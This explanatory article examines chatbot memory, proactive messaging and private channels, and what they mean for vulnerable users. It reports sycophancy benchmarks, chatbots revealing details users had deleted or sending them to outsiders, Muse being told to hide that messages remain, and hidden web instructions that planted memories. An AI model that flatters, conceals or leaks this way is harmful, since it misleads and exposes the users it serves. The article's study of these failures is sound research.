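# Chatbots that remember people and message them first, and the risks to vulnerable users

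## What memory, unprompted messages and private channels add to a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The general-purpose chatbots that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 generally carried nothing over from one conversation to the next at first. Many chatbots now keep information about a person between conversations, and some message the person first. Most of these exchanges are one to one, with no relative, teacher or moderator reading along.

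Memory, unprompted messages and private channels make a chatbot more useful, and many people want them. They also change the risks for people who are young, isolated, suicidal, delusional or cognitively impaired.

### A model that keeps nothing

A modern chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and uses statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text to return text that plausibly follows. Answering a question does not change the model, so it is in the same state for the next question, whether that comes from the same person or a stranger.

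A chatbot can follow a conversation only because ordinary software resends the conversation to the model with each new message. When the user writes a fifth message, the software sends the model the first four, the replies to them, and the fifth. The most text a model can take in at once is its context window, which Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, compares to human working memory. The software puts the system prompt at the start of this text. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator (the company or person who deploys the bot) about the bot's name, tone and limits, and the user usually never sees it.

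Long-term memory, an addition to this bundle, is information about a user that the software keeps after a conversation ends and supplies to the model in later ones. As Ireri explains, the information sits in files outside the model. Engineers call this non-parametric memory because it doesn't change the model's own parameters. So when a bot asks about a user's sick mother, it does so because a program has put a line about her into the context window, not because the model has learned about her.

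Timers let a chatbot start a conversation. The software can call the model at a set hour, or when something happens, such as an email arriving, and send the user whatever text comes back. This is an unprompted message, meaning any message or post that the bot sends without a user having just written to it. An early mass-market example was Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI previewed in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Each night the software went through a user's past chats, saved feedback and linked apps such as a calendar or email account, and in the morning it delivered a set of cards with updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Pulse feature lets ChatGPT start the conversation*. Pulse chose what to bring up, while an older ChatGPT feature that also ran on a timer, Tasks, had relied on the user to set it up, as VentureBeat pointed out, for instance by asking for the news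 at seven every morning.

The last piece is permissions, the list of actions the software will carry out for the model. A model only returns text, but if the operator and the user allow it, the software can treat some of that text as a command, such as to search the web, post in a channel or send an email. The software carries out the command, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. A system that works in this loop is called an agent.

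An operator can add a memory file, a timer or permission to post to a chatbot without changing the model, and can switch each off separately. When a bot writes to a widower about his wife at midnight, someone has chosen to store a note about her and to let the timer run at that hour.

### Three questions to ask of any bot

Products combine these parts in different ways and can be distinguished well enough by what information the bot has, who starts the conversation, and who can see it.

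A chatbot may have access to only the current conversation, or to years of chats and the contents of an inbox. This access expanded quickly. By Ireri's account, OpenAI's first version of memory, in February 2024, was a list of saved facts that the user could review and edit, and by April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Google, xAI and Anthropic all added some form of memory during 2025. OpenAI turned the feature on automatically for free users outside the European Union, and Google also made personalisation the default, so people may be using a chatbot with memory without having chosen to.

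The purpose of an unprompted message matters as well as its timing. A warning that a flight is late and a note that begins "I've missed you" are both unprompted, but the second is probably a re-engagement message, meaning an unprompted message intended to bring a user back to the product. The purpose is not always clear from the wording. For example, "How did the exam go?" may or may not be a re-engagement message.

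A private channel is a one-to-one conversation that no other member, moderator or relative can see, though the operator often can. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that a coming version of the company's personal agent, Muse, would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). That implies the present version offers no such guarantee. Users can badly misjudge who can see their conversations. Ireri recalls that people who had typed highly private prompts into Meta's earlier assistant found them on a "Discover" feed. A channel that really is private could help or harm a vulnerable person. A teenager can ask a question he would never ask a parent, but the parent has no chance to notice that something is wrong.

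The table gives the usual answers for four kinds of bot. A companion bot is a chatbot offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant. A community bot takes part in a shared space such as a forum or a server on the group-chat service Discord. A personal agent carries out tasks through the user's accounts.

| | What it knows | Who starts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | The current conversation and the operator's instructions | The user | The user, and the operator if it keeps logs |
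| Companion bot | Past conversations, often about feelings, relationships and health | The user; on some products also the bot | The user and usually the operator |
| Community bot | Recent posts in the space, sometimes notes on members | Members; also the bot, if it has permission to post | Everyone in the space, moderators included, unless the bot also takes direct messages |
| Personal agent | Past conversations plus linked accounts such as email and calendar | Either | The user and usually the operator; outsiders see only what the agent sends them |

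Real products can move between rows of the table. ChatGPT started in the first row and now has some features of the last. A general assistant also becomes a companion bot when a lonely person starts using it as one, even if the operator has changed nothing.

### How many people use them, and why

Personal agents are the newest of the four and have grown fast. Meta released Muse in September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a private agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. The number of accounts overstates use, since Zuckerberg said, in Сизов's report, that about 25% of people who had created a Muse now used it daily. That would be about 2.5 million people.

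OpenAI's rival product is Dots, a set of agents inside ChatGPT that can browse, send email and make purchases unprompted, within the accounts a user has linked. Individual subscribers needed a $100-a-month plan to use Dots until December 2026. On 2 December, OpenAI opened it to those paying $20 a month and to Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). ChatGPT then had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including businesses, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The subscriber figure is best read as an upper limit on the audience for Dots, not a count of the people who have turned one on.

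OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price and starting a refund request once the user approves. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications when Pulse came out, argued more generally that a chatbot that waits for questions helps only with what a person thinks to ask. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo promised progress on things that matter "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". Simo also argued that only the wealthy have had this sort of help until now. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) set that claim beside complaints from some users that a ChatGPT with persistent memory felt intrusive.

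These arguments come from a vendor and without measurements, but they may apply most strongly to vulnerable people. A program that waits for a question is a poor fit for someone whose memory is failing. And a person who has had to explain a trauma to one stranger after another has good reason to want a chatbot that remembers it.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user here means someone whose age, health, isolation or present crisis makes a given bot behaviour more likely to harm them. The behaviour that poses the risk varies from person to person, so an operator needs to know what a user is vulnerable to, not only that they are vulnerable. For someone in a manic episode, who is sleeping little and full of plans, the danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, from a bot that is available at four in the morning. Someone with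 dementia might not be harmed by flattery but could be badly confused by an unprompted friendly message that doesn't show who wrote it.

The definition is about likelihood. It does not imply that such people cannot judge for themselves or that bots are bad for them overall. An isolated person may gain more from a bot that messages first than someone who lives with several other people would.

Childhood lasts for years and dementia is irreversible, but bereavement and mania usually make a person vulnerable only for a time. An adult who was well at sign-up may be in crisis six months later, with the same account and settings, and no check at sign-up could have caught that. Notes that the chatbot saved during the crisis can also outlast it. Months later, the chatbot could present a plan that someone made while manic as one of their goals.

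The operator often cannot see any of this. It has the text of the conversations, the times they took place, and whatever age the user entered. Software can try to estimate someone's state of mind from their writing, but *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to study prolonged chatbot use, cautions that such scores are only weak approximations, tied to the setting that produced them. Privacy rules can also make detection harder. OpenAI has said that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information such as health details, a promise Ireri finds too vague to offer much protection. To the extent that the training works, a diagnosis the user mentioned in March may be missing from the context window in June.

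### One bad answer, or many weeks of acceptable ones

A single reply can do harm. If a bot gives a suicidal person details of a method, or tells someone to stop taking their medication, anyone who reads that reply can see the failure. Developers can test for such failures by asking the model dangerous questions and grading its answers.

Other harm builds up over weeks, through replies that would each pass such a test. Suppose a student tells a bot that she would rather stay in tonight than see her friends, and the bot replies that rest is important. That answer is good the first time but much worse on the fortieth evening, and a grader who reads only one of the forty conversations will find nothing wrong.

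Mitchell and colleagues call such results longitudinal effects, meaning effects that appear or grow only as the interaction goes on. In their example, a user mentions depressive thoughts, and an evaluator can learn little from one mention in one session but gets a fuller picture of the risk from a trend across many sessions. They sort the effects into four types: socio-affective, such as loneliness and over-attachment; cognitive, such as the loss of skills that a person has handed over to the machine; epistemic, such as the reinforcement of delusions; and clinical, where a mental illness begins or worsens or use becomes addictive. They argue that most safety work on language models has looked at what is visible at one point in time.

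They also hold that memory, personalisation and people's readiness to treat a chatbot as human together make these risks larger than those of earlier technologies with slow effects, such as recommendation feeds and satellite navigation. This is plausible, but their work is a survey and a call for research, and it does not measure how much memory adds to the risks. Allegations in court do not establish this either. The complaint in the lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT's memory stockpiled intimate details about him and that the resulting profile kept him engaged. Ireri, who describes the complaint, concedes that it is difficult to draw a definite causal link between memory features and harm.

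Better evidence is slow to collect. The controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted three to twelve weeks, whereas some documented cases of real-world harm developed over several months. Participants drop out of long studies, and those who stay know researchers are logging their chats, which may change how they talk.

When a user slowly declines while talking to a chatbot in a private channel, other people may not see it. The stored conversations are one of the few places where the decline would show, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers to learn to detect it there while it is still happening.

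## How a chatbot stores what a person tells it

A chatbot with long-term memory works mostly from notes, which are short statements about the user that software wrote during or after earlier conversations. It seldom rereads everything the person has told it. If a woman was unwell in March, the information the chatbot can use in June depends on those notes, and she usually had no say in them.

### From a message to a line in the prompt

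Most memory systems follow the same steps. The system selects something from a conversation, rewrites it as a short statement, stores it, retrieves it later and inserts it into the next prompt, the text that the software sends to the model. Information can be lost during these steps. In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot late on 3 March 2026: "I stopped my medication last week. I think it was making me foggy. Might go back on it. Anyway, can you fix this cover letter?"

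A language model selects what to save. ChatGPT can do this after every message and Claude at the end of a session, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model might save only that the woman is looking for work, since OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless asked. Or it might save the medication and leave out the fogginess. It cannot save the drug's name, because she hasn't given it, and stopping hay fever tablets is very different from stopping lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. *STALE* (2026), a paper on outdated memories, treats any single message as a partial view of a person's state, which a system has to infer from incomplete and noisy evidence.

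Next, a model rewrites the selected part, usually in the third person. *MemReader* (2026) presents two models built for this job and prints the instructions for the smaller one, which are to replace relative dates with calendar dates and to state any uncertainty explicitly. A careful rewrite of the woman's message would be "In the week of 23 February 2026 the user stopped a medication she did not name, thought it made her foggy, and was considering restarting it." A careless one would be "User stopped taking their medication." Even a model following instructions like these could drop "might go back on it", because their examples of uncertainty are about dates.

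Chatbots' memories of real users can lose details in a similar way. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied memories that ChatGPT had saved. One user told ChatGPT how many days she'd had burning feet, listed other symptoms, and asked whether she might have diabetes. The saved memory lists the symptoms accurately, but it replaces the number of days with "recently" and omits her question.

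The system then stores the statement alongside older ones. If an existing entry reads "User takes lithium", the software has to replace it, amend it or keep both entries. *MemTrace* (2026), an analysis of errors in memory systems, found that when one system, Mem0, updated an entry, it could keep the topic but silently overwrite what had happened. Mem0 also merged repeated events that looked alike. In the lithium example, an overwrite could remove the name of the drug, and a merge could turn two lapses a year apart into one.

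A stored statement can also go out of date. If the woman restarts her tablets on 10 March and doesn't mention it, the note stays the same. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a milder case. When asked to draw the reporter from memory, ChatGPT added a wedding ring, although the reporter's marriage was over.

The simplest way for the software to retrieve memories is to take all of them. When the store is larger, it searches the entries, ranks them by how close their meaning is to the new message, and keeps the top few. Suppose the woman writes in June that she is sleeping three hours a night and has never had so many ideas. A psychiatrist would first want to know about her medication. But the note about that mentions tablets, while her message is about sleep and ideas, so the search may well rank it below notes on her insomnia or her novel. *MemTrace* reports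 searches that fail in this way, returning memories on a related subject and omitting the one that matters.

Finally, the software inserts the memories into the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues write the simplest form of this as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the set of stored memories, q is the new question, p is the resulting prompt, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text end to end. M might be "User lives in Leeds. User is applying for jobs. User stopped taking their medication", and q might be "Why am I so tired?" The model then produces an answer y according to

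y ~ f_θ(· | p)

The software draws the answer from the probabilities that the model f, with fixed parameters θ, assigns to possible replies to p. If a search selects only some of the memories, that smaller set replaces the full set M.

The formula does not include the original message, so if the rewrite dropped "last week", the model cannot recover it unless the product also searches old chats. In the simplest form, M is also the same for every q, so the model receives the line about medication even when the woman asks for a soup recipe.

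### How a passing state becomes a lasting trait

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on 3 March that she has stopped taking her medication, and it stores the note "User stopped taking their medication". Without a date, the note would still seem current in September. If the software later condenses its notes, this one could become "User is reluctant to take medication", which she never said. *Voice Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that people talk to aloud, uses the term "provenance loss" for cases where a summary hides the source, time or later correction of a stored statement. It recommends that each entry record whom it concerns, its source and date, and how it has changed. Correcting an entry may still not be enough, since the agent may already be acting on the old version.

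ChatGPT's memory favours lasting traits because OpenAI's policy is to keep details that will be useful later and leave out short-lived ones. The entries that Dash and colleagues studied fit this policy. About half contained psychological information, and of those 73% recorded a desire and only 14% an emotion. Dash and colleagues class desires as durable, but a wish that someone mentions once may last no longer than a mood. ChatGPT can also infer a desire from very little. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", it saved "User likes Nirvana". That inference is harmless, but the same kind of inference from "What happens if you stop lithium suddenly?" would produce "User wants to stop lithium".

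Conversations about feelings are especially hard to condense. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*FTA-Mem*, 2026) point out that people seeking emotional support often speak in fragments and scatter the relevant facts over several sessions, and that a session summary may omit changes over time and signs of how the person felt. Their system stores each fact with its timing, the feeling and a pointer to the original words. On 1,427 questions about 18 people's support conversations, it scored about 39 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. The best of five rival systems scored 32 to 34, depending on the model. This is an improvement, but a score of 39 suggests that much still gets lost.

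A note can also record the chatbot's suggestion as the user's decision. Suppose the chatbot had offered to turn off the woman's evening pill reminder, and she had pasted in her cover letter without answering. The stored line might read "Turn off pill reminder", as if she had agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested for this with 160 invented scenarios. In each, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, the user either accepts or ignores it, and the same situation comes up again in a later session. The assistant should then act on the arrangement if the user accepted it, and otherwise ask.

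Across four models and four memory systems, the best combinations got both versions right in only 23% of pairs. Given the full transcript instead of notes, the models got both right in 3% to 14% of pairs, so note-taking is not the only problem. Chen and colleagues tested lighter models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger ones may do better. Storing more could also make results worse. When one model was given the text of the assistant's past proposals, it carried out ignored proposals 53% of the time, up from 26%.

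### Saved facts, chat history and files

Products store memories in different forms, and many use more than one. ChatGPT combines saved facts with access to past chats. Ireri describes Gemini as searching earlier conversations when the user mentions one or when the system determines that a search would help. Some agents write their own files about the user.

| | What the system keeps | How it reaches the prompt | What may become of "I stopped my medication last week" |
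|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | A list of short statements | The software usually inserts the whole list | One line, perhaps without the date or the doubt |
| Searchable chat history | The original messages | A search picks out passages that seem relevant | Every word survives, but it has no effect unless a search finds it |
| Files the agent writes | Longer notes, which the agent keeps revising | The agent opens the files it needs | A sentence on a page about her, next to the agent's own inferences |

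For a vulnerable user, the original messages are probably the safest record, because they show when the person said something and any hesitation in how they said it. They also reveal the most if someone else gets into the account. A list of facts is easy to check but leaves out context. Files can hold more context than a list, but also more guesswork.

### Who decides what ChatGPT saves

The best-known figures on automatic memory appeared in *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. It reported that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories in a study without the user asking it to, and that 28% contained information that European privacy law classes as sensitive. The first figure is fairly accurate, but the second is a misreading.

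For the study, Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, to obtain their ChatGPT records, and then donated them. The records included each call ChatGPT made to its tool for saving, changing or deleting memories. From these calls, the researchers collected 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 participants.

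The researchers counted a memory as requested if the user's message contained words such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and as automatic if it didn't. Only 84 memories, or 4%, counted as requested. This method could miss requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The paper also lists its search terms in English, although most participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The true share of requested memories is probably above 4%, but it would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of them.

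The 28% refers to personal data in general, which under the GDPR includes even a name. The law sets stricter rules for a separate category of data on matters such as health, sexual orientation and political opinions, and only 7% of the memories fell into it. Both figures are approximate because a language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time.

Only seven per cent of memories fell in the stricter category, but more than half of the users with memories had at least one of them, and about a third had health information saved. Users asked for so few memories of any kind that ChatGPT probably saved most of these without being asked. The training that should keep a diagnosis out of memory evidently works only some of the time, so neither a user nor a clinician can be sure whether a diagnosis has been saved.

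The paper also reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, which it defines as the average share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's messages or in earlier memories. Shared wording is weak evidence of accuracy. The memory "User stopped taking their medication" would score quite well even if it left out when the user stopped and any doubt they had expressed. Because earlier memories count as sources, a mistake by ChatGPT in one memory could also count as support for a mistake in a later one. In a more informative check, a language model classified 77% of the memories as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support or none for the other 9%, though some of those drew on uploaded files that the model did not have access to.

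The sample leaves out most of the people at greatest risk. No participants were under 18, only two were over 64, and the researchers did not select anyone for being in a crisis.

### What an audit of five products found

Donated records show what ChatGPT saves, but not everything it can bring up later. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what chatbots could bring up, working from the outside with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details, including a home address, illnesses and estranged parents, and made the details unusual so that a bot could not guess them. A program then held ordinary conversations as these people, mentioning the details in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks. It never asked the bot to remember anything.

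The team next deleted the chat history and left the rest of the memory in place. They looked at any list of memories the product showed, asked the bot in general what it remembered, and asked about each detail by name. They counted a detail as stored if it turned up in any of these checks. Later they deleted everything they could, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Product | Details stored | Details in the visible list | Answers revealing a detail after full deletion |
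|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | about 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 1% |

The figures in the last column are for direct questions, and the rest are for the ordinary conversations. Replika's storage figure is calculated from the reported average for all five.

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health details, so it would very likely have kept something about the woman's medication. Its visible list contained about half of what it had stored. Across the five products, direct questions brought up an average of 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible lists did. Jarin and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden memory. Some of the extra details may instead have come from chat history that the products had not fully deleted. An outsider cannot tell which, but either way users could not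 see these details in the list that was supposed to show them.

Asking a chatbot what it has stored about a person is not a reliable check. Copilot said it did not have one persona's date of birth when the team asked for it directly, then gave the date in response to an indirect request. Across the products, health details came up more often when the team set a task that called for them than when the team asked about them directly.

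The team also pasted in text that contained a word such as "remember" and asked for a summary or a rewrite. Copilot then stored 65% of the details, up from 40%, and Claude stored 47%, up from 31%. A patient who pastes in a hospital letter that says "remember to take your tablets" may therefore add to the bot's memory without meaning to. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft researchers described 31 companies that had exploited this weakness by putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told chatbots to remember the companies as trusted sources or to recommend their products first.

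A chatbot can also send stored details to other people. Of the five tested, only Gemini would send email by itself. It revealed stored details to outside recipients at a rate of 31.9%, including an invented miscarriage and heavy drinking. The team wrote prompts to provoke this, so the rate doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

The study used two personas and only free accounts, so its exact percentages are not very reliable. Meta AI and Perplexity also dropped their memory features during the study, before the team could include them.

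### Muse's files on users and the people they know

Meta's personal agent Muse stores its memory in files that users can open. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes Muse's internal instructions, which Harry Booth read for the article. According to the instructions, Muse updates pages every hour on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how people met, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Each night Muse reviews the day's conversations. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays a separate report by WIRED, which also found instructions for hourly updates on relationships and personal history.

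Meta also instructs Muse to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud" and to note which of its prompts get a response. The instructions give a hypothetical example of such a note, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". If an illness keeps someone awake, a late-night response may be a symptom, but Muse would record late night as a good time to message them.

These files can include information about people who have never used Muse. If the woman in the example emails her brother that she has stopped her medication, and he has connected his inbox to Muse, a page about her could include that detail. She would not have an account where she could see it.

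A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers "what matters most to you", including information about others that the user chooses to share. Meta told TIME that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. It also says the data does not go to its advertising system or to other people's agents. Muse does pass on general lessons, such as when nudges work best, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta confirmed that it uses these lessons to improve the product and said that individual agents do not share them directly.

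The instructions show what Meta intends Muse to do, but not how closely Muse follows them in millions of accounts. Meta deserves some credit for making the files readable. A Muse user who knows where to look can read pages of notes, while the Gemini and Copilot users in the audit had no list to read after ordinary conversations. But TIME doubts that most users know the files exist, and a person with dementia or in a psychotic episode is unlikely to go through them and spot an error.

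### Why a deleted memory can come back

A memory is a second copy of what a person said, stored separately from the conversation. If the woman deletes the note about her sentence, the sentence stays in the transcript of her 3 March conversation. A product that searches old chats can then find it again, and a system that rereads old chats to build its notes could write a new note. If she deletes the conversation instead, the note remains. In the audit, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 35% of its answers to direct questions after the team had deleted all the chats.

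Muse has the same two copies. When a user asks it to forget something, their original message may stay in the chat. According to TIME, Meta instructs Muse: "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". Meta also instructs it not to present the remaining message as something it failed to erase. It is reasonable to keep a person's chat history unless they ask to delete it, but there is much less reason not to tell them that the message may remain. Someone who says "forget that I was suicidal" may hand the phone to a parent believing that the words are gone.

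In the audit, deleting both copies often wasn't enough to stop a chatbot from revealing the information. After full deletion, ChatGPT still revealed an invented bowel disease and drug use, and Replika revealed self-harm. According to CJR, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had already found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought them up again.

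Jarin and colleagues could not determine why this happened. Providers acknowledge that deletion takes time to spread through their systems, and 48 hours may have been too short. The software may also have kept summaries that neither delete button removed. After the ordinary conversations, full deletion barely changed how often Copilot revealed a detail when asked directly (from 24.8% to 23.8%), but after the pasted texts it cut the rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. A difference that large, in a test with two personas, makes any single rate doubtful. All five products revealed something after deletion in at least one of the tests, though Claude and Gemini revealed far less than ChatGPT and Replika.

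## How stored memories change later answers

The model receives a person's stored notes along with their new question, so any note can affect the answer. This is useful when someone with coeliac disease asks for a recipe. But the model can also use a note it should have ignored, and researchers have focused on two ways this happens.

In memory-induced sycophancy, the model defers to a belief recorded in its notes about the user when the question calls for a neutral answer. Suppose the notes about the woman who stopped her medication include "User believes lithium blocks her creativity", and in June she asks what usually happens when people stop taking lithium. A good answer would start with the risk of relapse, but a sycophantic one might start with artists who felt more alive without the drug. Because her question expressed no opinion, she would have little reason to suspect that the answer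 was repeating her own. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemSyco-Bench* that the same memory can have this effect in one session after another.

The other failure is cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a person's life wrongly shapes an answer about another. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a user whose partner ended their relationship by saying "I just need some space to figure things out". The user later asks for advice about a close friend who has become distant and said the same thing. Models treated the friend's words as final, as the partner's had been. The stored memories also record that this user fears losing touch with college friends, so the advice could lead an already lonely person to lose a friendship.

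Leakage can be hard to tell from helpful personalisation. Pulipaka and colleagues count a memory as leaking only if it comes from a different domain than the question and is irrelevant to answering it, so a food allergy that shapes a party menu doesn't count. In another of their examples, a user asks for conversation starters for a party. Classmates had bullied this user over science fiction, and the user once had a panic attack in front of a class. Models suggested talking about Lego and home-made science-fiction costumes. Pulipaka and colleagues class this as harmful because the hobbies are connected to the bullying, though a kind friend might also have suggested Lego.

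### How PersistBench searched for failures

Pulipaka and colleagues presented their benchmark, *PersistBench*, at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each of its 500 samples has 4 to 16 invented memories and one question. Of these samples, 200 test for leakage, 200 test for sycophancy, and 100 require the memories for a good answer.

The team used Monte Carlo tree search to find samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a few memories and a question, three other models answered it, and a judge model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scored how far the answers showed the failure being tested. Gemini then wrote variations, mostly of the samples that had scored highest. For leakage and sycophancy, the team kept samples that also caused failures in a second set of three models, although one of the models in the sycophancy set had already taken part in the search. The team added unrelated memories to the samples,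 and six people removed samples that read unnaturally or missed the point of the test. For leakage, the search produced 875 samples, of which 251 passed the automatic checks and 204 also passed human review.

The final test covered 18 models. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as a failure, and a model failed a question if any of its three answers failed. The median model failed 53% of the leakage questions and 97.8% of the sycophancy questions (the abstract gives 97%). The published failure rates for single answers have lower medians, 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy.

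| Model | Leakage, one answer | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Failed to use helpful memories fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 40% | 68.5% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 63% | 82% | 55% |
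| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76% | 91% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 16.5% |

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of both failures, but it still deferred to a stored belief in more than a third of single answers. The models were least sycophantic on health questions, but their average failure rate on them was still 89%, based on only 17 samples.

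A model could avoid both failures by ignoring memory altogether, so the 100 control samples test whether it still uses memories when they are useful. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaked little, but they also failed more than half of the controls. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked about as little as Llama 3.3 and failed only 2% of the controls, so a model can keep leakage low and still use helpful memories.

Two further checks link the failures to the memories. When the team gave models memories from a different sample, sycophancy rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy samples on average. Some of these failures may be grading errors, because the judge could see the stored beliefs and may have marked down answers that matched them by chance.

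None of these percentages measures how often models fail in ordinary use. The team kept samples because models failed on them, and stored beliefs have little bearing on most everyday questions, such as those about a train time or a spreadsheet. Pulipaka and colleagues partly accept this for leakage but argue that the sycophancy samples approximate real risk. In their favour, models already failed 80% to 100% of the sycophancy samples before the check on further models, which added only about 3 percentage points. But those samples also came from a search for failures, so the rate in ordinary use remains unknown.

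The judge also makes mistakes. A human annotator agreed with its pass-or-fail verdict on 79% of 52 leakage answers, and thought about a third of the answers it failed were acceptable. The benchmark's ranking of models is more trustworthy, since six people who compared answers from eight models ranked the models in much the same order.

The team's remedies had mixed results. Instructions never to treat a user's beliefs as fact helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but three other models stayed highly sycophantic. The team also tried giving models only memories very close in meaning to the question. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but models then failed 97% of the control samples, up from 20%. When a separate model picked the relevant memories instead, leakage fell to 31% but sycophancy hardly changed. Sycophancy probably persisted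 because a user's belief about lithium is relevant to a question about lithium, so a relevance filter lets it through.

### Short profiles and long conversations

Unlike PersistBench, which uses invented people, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 38 real students at American colleges. They typed their everyday queries into a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 each.

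The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer was sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under four conditions: with no background, with a student's whole conversation, with a profile distilled from that conversation, and with filler conversations of the same length that were unrelated to the student.

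Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its answers when it had no background. The profile raised this by 45 percentage points, the whole conversation by 12 and the filler by 9. For Claude Sonnet 4, the profile added 33 points and the conversation 2. For GPT-4.1 Mini, they added 16 and 4. In these three models, the distilled profile increased sycophancy much more than the long conversation it came from. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversation added 25 points and the profile had no significant effect. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's rate of sycophancy.

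The comparison is flawed because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, how well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it flattered them, so flattery apparently does not require knowledge of the user. In a separate test on political topics, however, explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views.

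GPT-5.1's steadiness might suggest that newer models have got past the problem. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found otherwise. They wrote conversations in which an invented user voices a misconception about a question in science, medicine or morals. A model then answered that question with no background, with the whole conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. Their measure is

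sycophancy = P(y = y* | y⁰ = ŷ)

where ŷ is the correct answer, y⁰ is the model's answer with no background, y* is the wrong answer that the misconception points to, and y is the answer with the conversation or notes. In words, it is the share of the questions a model gets right by itself that it then gets wrong in the user's favour. GPT-5.2 scored as follows.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
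|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. These results are compatible with the finding on GPT-5.1, because a student's profile probably had little to do with the request for advice, while the misconceptions in this test were directly relevant to the question.

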